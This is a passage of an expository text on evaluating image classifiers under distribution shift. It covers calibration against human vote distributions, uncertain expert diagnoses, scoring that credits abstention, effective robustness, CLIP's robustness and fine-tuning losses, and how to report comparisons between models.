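A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Developers often achieve this with *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's raw scores by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. A larger $T$ lowers the network's confidence. Developers normally choose $T$ using a single label for each image, as if every image had one certain answer.

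Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared this with choosing $T$ to fit the CIFAR-10H votes. For three ResNets, fitting the votes gave a $T$ about 1.3 times as large, but improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003 (from 0.139 to 0.136 for ResNet-50). In tests on pairs of sentences, where people disagree far more, the difference was 0.045 to 0.134. Single labels are therefore good enough for calibration on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Heavily blurred photographs would probably be more like the sentences, but Dogah didn't test any.

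### When experts disagree about the diagnosis

People agree about most CIFAR-10 images. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) found that the votes left real doubt about the top answer for only 178 of the 10,000 images. Photographs of skin conditions are much harder to agree on. In the collection they studied, several dermatologists had each listed the most likely of 419 conditions for every case, and the top diagnosis was uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases.

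Stutz and colleagues distinguish two causes. Either there are too few reliable opinions, which more or better experts could fix, or the photograph doesn't contain enough information, which no number of experts can fix. Their method addresses mainly the first. From the opinions on a case, a statistical model generates many plausible sets of probabilities for the conditions, $\lambda^{(1)},\dots,\lambda^{(M)}$. They then check how often the top condition is in the classifier's list of answers, $C(x)$:

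$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[\operatorname{top}\big(\lambda^{(m)}\big)\in C(x)\Big].$$

The average score over all cases is the *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy*. In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Two classifiers each gave three possible diagnoses. Both included haemangioma, so both would be right if that were the only accepted label. But only the second classifier included melanoma, so it scored 1.00 and the first scored 0.70.

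A classifier's accuracy over the whole test set varied by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible diagnoses counted as true. A tester who sees a two-point difference between classifiers should check whether it holds whichever of those diagnoses are counted as true. The tester must also decide how far to trust the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues recommend trying several levels of trust because nobody knows the right one.

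The adjustment shrinks as more experts give opinions. If 1,000 dermatologists split 60 to 40, there is almost no doubt about which diagnosis is more popular, so the score goes back to accepting the majority's answer, even though the photograph is still ambiguous. For such cases, Stutz and colleagues compare the classifier's top two or three conditions with the experts' top two or three. The classifiers did much worse on this measure, and their ranking changed.

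### Credit for abstaining

When a picture is too damaged to identify, the most useful output may be "cannot tell". *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, recommends that medical systems recognise uncertain cases and refer them to an expert. Scoring by ordinary accuracy discourages this because it counts an abstention as an error.

A simple alternative gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-c$ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p-c(1-p)$ points from answering, so it should answer only if

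$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c=4$, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. Suppose one model answers all 1,000 images and gets 800 right, while another abstains on 150 and gets 770 of the remaining 850 right.

| Penalty $c$ | Always answers | Sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 770 |
| 1 | 600 | 690 |
| 4 | 0 | 450 |

The second model is better whenever the penalty for an error is more than a quarter of the credit for a right answer. The penalty should depend on how the classifier will be used, since a wrong tag in a photo album does far less harm than a missed melanoma.

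With human data, a tester can also vary the credit for "cannot tell" by image, counting it as a failure on images that most people recognise and as correct on images that most people can't. Another option is to treat "cannot tell" as one more class in the vote distribution. If 70% of people can't tell and 30% say "car", a model that is certain of "car" gets a Brier score of 0.98, while one that is certain of "cannot tell" gets 0.18. This scoring suits a system that describes photos, but in a driving system it would penalise a model for correctly detecting a car that people missed.

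### Whether the average person is good enough

One objection to human-based pass marks is that the average person may not be very good at the task. In a study by Anriot and colleagues, reported in The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, 652 physicians diagnosed skin lesions with an average accuracy of 65.9%. The best model scored 72.2%, and dermatologists with more than ten years of experience scored 74.2%. The model would therefore pass a mark set at the average physician's accuracy but not one set at the experienced dermatologists'.

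The simplest reply is to recruit the observers whose performance the system has to match. Experts may also give more consistent answers. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a study of nail disorders, measured agreement on a scale where 1 means everyone agrees. Agreement was 0.46 among trainee dermatologists, 0.64 among qualified ones and 0.80 among nail specialists, although the margins of error were wide.

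The objection applies less directly to the rule of Hu and colleagues, which compares a model with its own accuracy on unaltered images. Weak observers or a brief display can still lower that standard by shortening the range, and people who had longer to look might tolerate more frost than 0.84. For a safety test, it makes sense to treat the range as a minimum and also report the model's accuracy beyond it.

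### Changes that the fidelity formula can't measure

VIF compares an altered image with its original place by place, so it works for noise, blur and changes of light but not for a new viewpoint. If someone photographs a chair from the side instead of the front, nearly every pixel changes, but the chair is just as easy to recognise. Shen and colleagues accept this limit. They warn that newer similarity measures based on neural networks, which may handle more kinds of change, can fail unpredictably on images unlike their training images.

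Even for noise and light, visual change is only a rough guide to what people can recognise, because the value at which they reach their limit depends on the alteration. It is 0.48 for colour jitter and 0.98 for blur. Like SSIM, the similarity formula that Kar and colleagues used, VIF doesn't account for where the object is, so the range describes the average image and can't guarantee that people will recognise a particular one.

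Xu and colleagues avoid the formula by measuring difficulty from people's answers alone. They convert each observer's accuracy $a$ to $l=\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. The difficulty of a condition, such as one level of blur, is

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{altered}}-\bar l_{\text{original}}}{s_{\text{original}}},$$

where the bars are averages over observers and $s_{\text{original}}$ is the spread of observers' values on unaltered images. If average accuracies of 95% and 80% correspond to values of 2.94 and 1.39, and the spread is 0.5, then $\Delta=-3.1$.

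They applied this to 65 conditions from an earlier experiment and sorted them by difficulty into four groups, from no harder than the originals to so hard that people were guessing. People made similar errors on conditions of similar difficulty, even when the images looked quite different. How closely models' errors resembled people's also depended on the group. Of two major families of network, one made errors more like people's at moderate difficulty, and the other did at strong difficulty.

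The calculation doesn't require matching pixels, so a tester could use it for chairs photographed from different angles. But every new condition needs its own human experiment, whereas a formula can rate any number of images. The earlier experiment also had only four observers per condition, so some conditions near a boundary could be in the wrong group.

### Reducing the cost of human data

Experiments with people can be inexpensive. Peterson and colleagues paid 2,571 workers $1.50 each, about $3,900 in all, to create CIFAR-10H. But a tester who needed a panel of doctors to judge several kinds of image under 14 corruptions would pay far more.

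Some corruptions can share human data because they look alike to people. Shen and colleagues found that people's accuracy curves were statistically indistinguishable for four kinds of noise, and also for five kinds of blur. The other five corruptions, including motion blur and frost, each had a distinct curve. Seven experiments could therefore have replaced 14. To find such groups, Shen and colleagues suggest showing people pairs of altered images and asking whether the same corruption produced both. If people do no better than guessing, one curve can be used for both corruptions. This test takes about five minutes, compared with five and a half hours for a full experiment.

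People responded alike to uniform and Gaussian noise, so the two can share one human curve. Each model still needs testing on both, because models handled uniform noise better than Gaussian noise once visual change passed 0.8. Two curves may also be indistinguishable only because the experiment was too small to separate them.

Human data can sometimes be reused for new images. Hu and colleagues drew two random subsets, each with 60% of their images, and found that both gave essentially the same curves as the full set. This check is lenient because the subsets were part of the set they were compared with. The ranges don't apply to a different kind of picture. On the small images of CIFAR-10, people's tolerance for frost ended at 0.61 instead of 0.84.

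Researchers also reuse each other's experiments. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) draws on two public collections with about 168,000 human answers in total. Medical data are harder to get. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulates dermatologists' votes because the real ones weren't public. The simulation gives every image with the same diagnosis the same pattern of disagreement, so it doesn't distinguish ambiguous photographs from clear ones within a diagnosis.

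Replacing people with software is less promising so far. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* describes a November 2026 test of an automatic detector that checks whether the labelled object is still present in an altered image. Its results matched human judgements on 521 of 699 images. It rejected 99 images in which people could see the object and accepted 79 in which they couldn't. An error rate of about one in four could easily change a pass mark.

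## Comparing models under shift

The simplest way to compare models is to rank them by accuracy on a shifted test set. This ranking is a poor guide to which model copes best with the shift, because a model that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on shifted ones too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second ranks higher on the shifted images, although it lost 14 points and the first lost five.

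Like the relative corruption error, the size of the drop in accuracy favours weak models, so it isn't a fair measure either. Taori and colleagues instead compared each model's accuracy under shift with the accuracy expected from other models of the same standard accuracy.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, video frames, and computer-generated corruptions and attacks. Of these models, 78 were trained on only the ImageNet training set, with no special method for robustness. Taori and colleagues plotted the accuracy of these 78 under shift against their standard accuracy and fitted a line. The fit is almost perfect for ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00) and close for ObjectNet (0.95).

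Before fitting the line, they converted each accuracy $a$ to $\operatorname{logit}(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through plain percentages would eventually predict impossible values. If $x$ is a model's standard accuracy, and $m$ and $k$ are the slope and intercept of the line, the predicted shifted accuracy $\beta(x)$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=m\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+k .$$

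*Effective robustness* is the measured shifted accuracy minus this prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose a model has a standard accuracy of 76%, and the line predicts 65% on the shifted set. If the model scores 70% on that set, its effective robustness is $70-65=+5$ points.

The table extends this invented case to other models, assuming the line has a slope of 1.

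| Standard accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Drop | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 13 points | 74% |
| 76% | 65% | 11 points | 86% |
| 90% | 84% | 6 points | 93% |

Models that score exactly as predicted all have an effective robustness of zero, even though the weakest of them loses more than twice as many points as the strongest. Relative to this line, the model that fell from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of about +5, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% has about −8.

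A method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on shifted data. If it cuts a model's standard accuracy from 76% to 60%, the predicted shifted accuracy falls to 47%. An actual shifted accuracy of 52% then gives an effective robustness of +5 points, even though the model would have scored 65% on the shifted data without the method. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the shifted accuracy with the method minus the shifted accuracy without it. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

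Most robustness methods of the time had little or no effect on natural shifts, meaning shifts between sets of unaltered images. Effective robustness on computed corruptions had only a weak correlation (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training on much more data helped most consistently, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were small, at most 2.1 points, and one network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the line.

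Effective robustness normally relies on fixed labels, but some faults in those labels barely affect it. If blur has destroyed the object in a tenth of the images, every model tends to fail on them, so the line drops along with the models' accuracy and effective robustness hardly changes. But if some models still match the labels, for example by using the background, they gain effective robustness that observer-based scoring wouldn't give them. Wrong labels can also affect some models more than others. On ImageNet-Hard, lenient label corrections changed the average effective robustness of image-text models from negative to positive.

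The prediction is also less reliable where the line is steep. ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra point of standard accuracy comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Standard accuracy for its 200 classes is measured on 10,000 validation images, so a model at 97% has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. That alone makes the predicted ImageNet-A accuracy uncertain by nearly three points.

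### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* examined more than 3,000 models trained on several tasks and found the same pattern in new versions of CIFAR-10, in images with artificial fog, and in satellite photographs from later years. Even simple methods such as nearest-neighbour search fell on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer, or on more images of the same kind, moved a model along the line but not above it.

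A simple model helps to explain this. Suppose images are points in a space with $d$ dimensions. The two classes, $y=\pm1$, form round clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has the accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$, add a step of size $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiply the spread by $\gamma$. The accuracy becomes

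$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu+\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\,\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is close to zero. That leaves

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}),$$

which is a straight line on a scale very similar to the logit. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 90% standard accuracy drops to about 82%.

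The argument holds only if the classifier has no information about the direction of the shift. An attacker chooses the direction based on the classifier, so the line needn't hold under attack. A model trained on other data may have learned something about the direction and can end up above the line. The clouds must also keep their shape. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changes that shape, and the line explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy in that case. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, the line explained 93%.

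The largest exception was Camelyon17, the tumour images from several hospitals. At the new hospital, models with 95% standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%, so a tester could learn almost nothing from standard accuracy about how well these models work there. On the wildlife photographs in iWildCam, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. A model's effective robustness therefore depends on which models the tester used to fit the line.

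### When better models do worse

Models can learn misleading cues, meaning features that go with a class in the training images but not elsewhere, and a close fit to the line doesn't rule this out. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a chest X-ray dataset in which many pictures of collapsed lungs also show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on similar pictures but will miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

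*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many test sets couldn't reveal such a model. If the tube is just as common among the collapsed lungs in the shifted set, looking for it helps on both sets and the model stays on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a cue, and prove that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the well-known datasets they checked still show the line.

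These datasets are therefore poor tests of whether a model relies on misleading cues, but they can still be good tests of how it performs in a particular setting. If the cue still works at the next hospital, a test set in which it works gives an accurate picture of the model's performance there, though not at a hospital where the cue fails.

A line fitted to a whole test set can also hide groups of images with the opposite trend. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that searches for images on which models with higher standard accuracy do worse. They used one group of models to choose the images and another to test whether the trend held.

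| Shifted test set | Correlation, all images | Images selected | Correlation, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 0.89 | 1,000 of 6,122 | −0.77 |
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 0.86 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.60 |

The positive correlation held in random selections of images. In the wildlife set, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rejected ones showed bobcats centered in the frame in daylight. In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and sketches, the program found a clear negative trend in only about 6% of the images.

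A negative correlation doesn't show how much accuracy is lost, because better models could score one point lower or 20 points lower. Wrong labels, as well as misleading cues, can cause a negative correlation. On images with a wrong yes-or-no label, measured accuracy falls from 20% to 10% as true accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, which they take as evidence that their method doesn't just pick out label errors. But this check can miss wrong labels that weaker models often match. Specialists would need to relabel a sample of the selected X-rays to determine whether label errors explain the result.

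Label errors in the training set can also reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make standard and shifted accuracy negatively correlated.

### Why CLIP was above the line

CLIP, the image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, was far more robust to some natural shifts than its standard accuracy predicted. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a ResNet-50 and a large CLIP model that both classify 76% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. On five sets of sketches, silhouettes and other restyled pictures, the ResNet-50 keeps on average 50% of its standard accuracy and CLIP keeps 104%. CLIP can exceed 100% partly because several of these sets have fewer classes to choose from.

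CLIP differs from a ResNet-50 in its training images, its use of captions and its training method. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tests these differences separately and concludes that CLIP's robustness comes mostly from the choice of training images. The paper rules out the number of images, the captions and the training method as the main cause. Switching from captioned ImageNet photographs to YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, substantially changed robustness.

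CLIP's training images might have been so useful because they included near copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing every training image that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet-trained models of similar standard accuracy.

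That procedure removes close matches but can leave many other sketches and cartoons. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) instead removed whole styles. It sorted LAION images into about 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, such as drawings. CLIP models trained only on the photographs did much worse on renditions than models trained on equally large mixed samples. Replacing some of the photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions.

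The two results are compatible. CLIP can classify a particular sketch of a fox without having seen a close match, but it benefits greatly from having seen other drawings. Its high accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore weak evidence that it could handle a style missing from its training data.

CLIP was trained on web images, many of which look like those in the shifted sets, which also makes ImageNet a questionable standard test set for it. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the validation set is closer to the training data than sketches are, but for CLIP neither is clearly closer. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, therefore predict shifted accuracy from several standard test sets, chosen to cover the training data of every model in the comparison.

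In the invented example above, the model scored 70% against a prediction of 65%. Suppose it also does unusually well on a test set of ordinary web images, and that a prediction based on both standard test sets is 69%. Its effective robustness then falls from +5 points to +1. Shi and colleagues found that the large gains of CLIP-like models shrank in this way.

There is strong evidence that CLIP's training images explain most of its advantage, but it doesn't rule out every other cause. Hesse and colleagues found that image-text models kept more accuracy on restyled pictures than other models trained on similarly large collections. The content of those collections could explain the difference, since two datasets of the same size can contain very different numbers of drawings.

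This doesn't make CLIP's correct answers less useful. Someone sorting a collection of drawings should pick the model that is most accurate on drawings, whatever made it accurate. The cause matters when a developer wants to know how a model will handle an unfamiliar change, which LAION-C was designed to test.

### Comparing hundreds of models

Hesse and colleagues tested 326 models on nine qualities: standard accuracy; robustness to attacks, to corruptions and to restyled images; calibration; balance between classes; focus on the object rather than the background; reliance on shape; and size. To compare training methods, they matched models that differed mainly in their training. In the table, "kept" means accuracy on the changed images divided by standard accuracy.

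| Comparison | Standard accuracy | Kept under corruption | Kept on restyled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training → image-text model | 81% → 74% | 62% → 60% | 56% → 100% |
| Standard training → self-supervised training, then full training on ImageNet | 81% → 84% | 67% → 73% | 58% → 73% |
| Standard training → a 600-epoch training recipe called A1 | 79% → 80% | 50% → 6% | 52% → 31% |

The image-text models did far better on restyled images but no better on corrupted ones, so calling them "robust" without naming the shift would be misleading. Self-supervised training followed by full training improved the average on both, but only the gain on restyled images was statistically clear.

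The 6% in the last row needs checking. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with 80.1% standard accuracy classified nearly half of the corrupted images correctly. The two studies may have used different models, but a gap this large could also come from an error in preparing the images.

The share of accuracy a model keeps under shift also doesn't fully separate robustness from standard accuracy. In the invented table at the start, models exactly on the trend line kept between 74% and 93% of their accuracy. Stronger models will therefore tend to look more robust by this measure, even if they only follow the usual trend.

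Test sets usually change one thing at a time, but moving a camera to a new place may change the lighting, the backgrounds and the mix of animals all at once. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined shifts in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, using datasets that record several properties of each image. In a set of simple shapes, for instance, they could make colour a misleading cue for shape in training and also leave one background colour out until the test. They evaluated 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, with more than 100,000 models in all.

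Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones, but their effects were not additive. Misleading cues lowered accuracy the most, and adding another shift to them lowered it very little further. Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with others. Ordinary data augmentation and pretraining on ImageNet generally beat methods designed for a particular shift.

Jeon and colleagues also tested CLIP, GPT-4o and other general models without further training. These averaged 82% on the controlled datasets but only 32% on wildlife, satellite and tumour images, where standard networks with prior ImageNet training averaged 67%. The comparison is unequal because the standard networks had trained on examples of each task. A model that has never learned to classify tissue slides may fail on slides from any hospital, with or without a shift. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the simple shapes ranged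 from 49% to 86% depending on how the prompt was worded. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Robustness lost in fine-tuning

Developers often *fine-tune* a model trained on a large collection, which means training it further on a smaller set for their own task. A comparison of models made before fine-tuning may not hold afterwards. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used eight shifted ImageNet sets, including ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-C. They fine-tuned each model on one set, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this until they had used every set for training.

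The table gives the average change in accuracy for models that share the ViT-B/16 architecture and were all trained on ImageNet-1k before the experiment.

| First training data | Fine-tuning the whole network | Fine-tuning only the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | +1.3 points | +0.7 points |
| ImageNet-21k, with augmentation | −5.5 points | −0.3 points |
| OpenAI's 400 million images | −38.0 points | −2.0 points |
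| LAION's two billion images | −38.1 points | −2.0 points |

The LAION model's average accuracy on the shifted sets fell from about 60% to about 22%. The ImageNet-1k model stayed a little above 40%, so it became the more accurate of the two. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks reduced the LAION model's drop in accuracy to about 18 to 22 points, depending on the method.

Small fine-tuning sets seem to cause much of the problem. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION model on subsets of the ImageNet training images, the smaller subsets caused much greater losses. They don't know why models trained on huge collections are so vulnerable.

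Some of the test sets also share photographs, which inflates some results. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Cartoon both consist of altered validation images. Fine-tuning the ImageNet-1k model on ImageNet-C raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Cartoon from 66% to 92%, probably because it had already been trained on the same pictures with their labels. Shared photographs can't explain the collapse of the web-trained models, since they should have made it smaller. Testers should therefore compare models in the form people will use, after any fine-tuning.

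### Reporting a comparison

A single score can't show which shifts a model handles well. CNS-Bench found that model rankings change with the type of shift, and Stanford HAI warns that averages across datasets can hide important differences. In this invented comparison, two models classify 1,000 images for each of four shifts. "Fixed" is accuracy against the original labels, and "observers" is agreement with people's answers, including "cannot tell".

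| Shift | Model A, fixed | Model B, fixed | Model A, observers | Model B, observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 64% | 70% | 82% | 76% |
| Fog | 75% | 72% | 83% | 80% |
| New viewpoints | 71% | 68% | 77% | 74% |
| Drawings | 50% | 62% | 54% | 66% |
| Mean | 65% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Worst | 50% | 62% | 54% | 66% |

Model B has the higher mean under fixed-label scoring, but the means don't distinguish the two models under observer-based scoring. Model A is better on fog and viewpoints under both rules, so it may be the right choice for a delivery robot that never has to recognise drawings. If drawings matter, A's worst score of 50% is more informative than its mean. The mean also depends on the choice of tests, so adding a second set of drawings would increase B's lead even if neither model changed.

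On blurred images, the ranking depends on the scoring rule. Model B matches more of the original labels, while model A agrees more often with what people report seeing. To find out why, a tester can list abstentions separately and look at the images that people couldn't identify.

Each difference needs a margin of error. When two models classify the same $n$ images, the tester should count the $b$ images that only the first gets right and the $c$ images that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy and its 95% interval are approximately

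$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

Suppose only model A is right on 60 of the foggy images and only model B is right on 30. The difference is $3.0\pm1.9$ points, so A's lead is probably real. Treating the two scores as if they came from different images would give $3.0\pm3.9$, which would make the lead look like chance. Both intervals assume that the images are independent. If many come from the same camera or tissue slide, the tester should resample whole cameras or slides instead.

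Effective robustness is also uncertain because the fitted line depends on which models are used to fit it. Taori and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples of their standard models. A report should name the standard test sets and the models used to fit the line, and should also give raw accuracy on the shifted data and relative robustness.

Rank correlation helps show whether one test set could substitute for another. Five models form ten pairs. If two test sets order eight of the pairs the same way and the other two in opposite ways, Kendall's correlation is $(8-2)/10=0.6$. The result depends heavily on which models are included, because almost any test set will rank AlexNet below a current model. For choosing among five strong models, the correlation is more useful when calculated on those five alone.

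Average ranks are less useful for choosing a winner, because a lead of 0.1 points counts the same as a lead of ten, and the ranks can change when someone adds another model to the comparison. Hesse and colleagues instead measure how many standard deviations each model is from the average on each quality, using fixed reference values, then take a weighted average. With their default weights, the large CLIP model ranks 243rd of 326, below ResNet-50 at 214th, partly because CLIP is large and poorly calibrated. A user who cares mainly about recognising drawings would rank CLIP far higher, so any combined score should come with its weights and the separate results.
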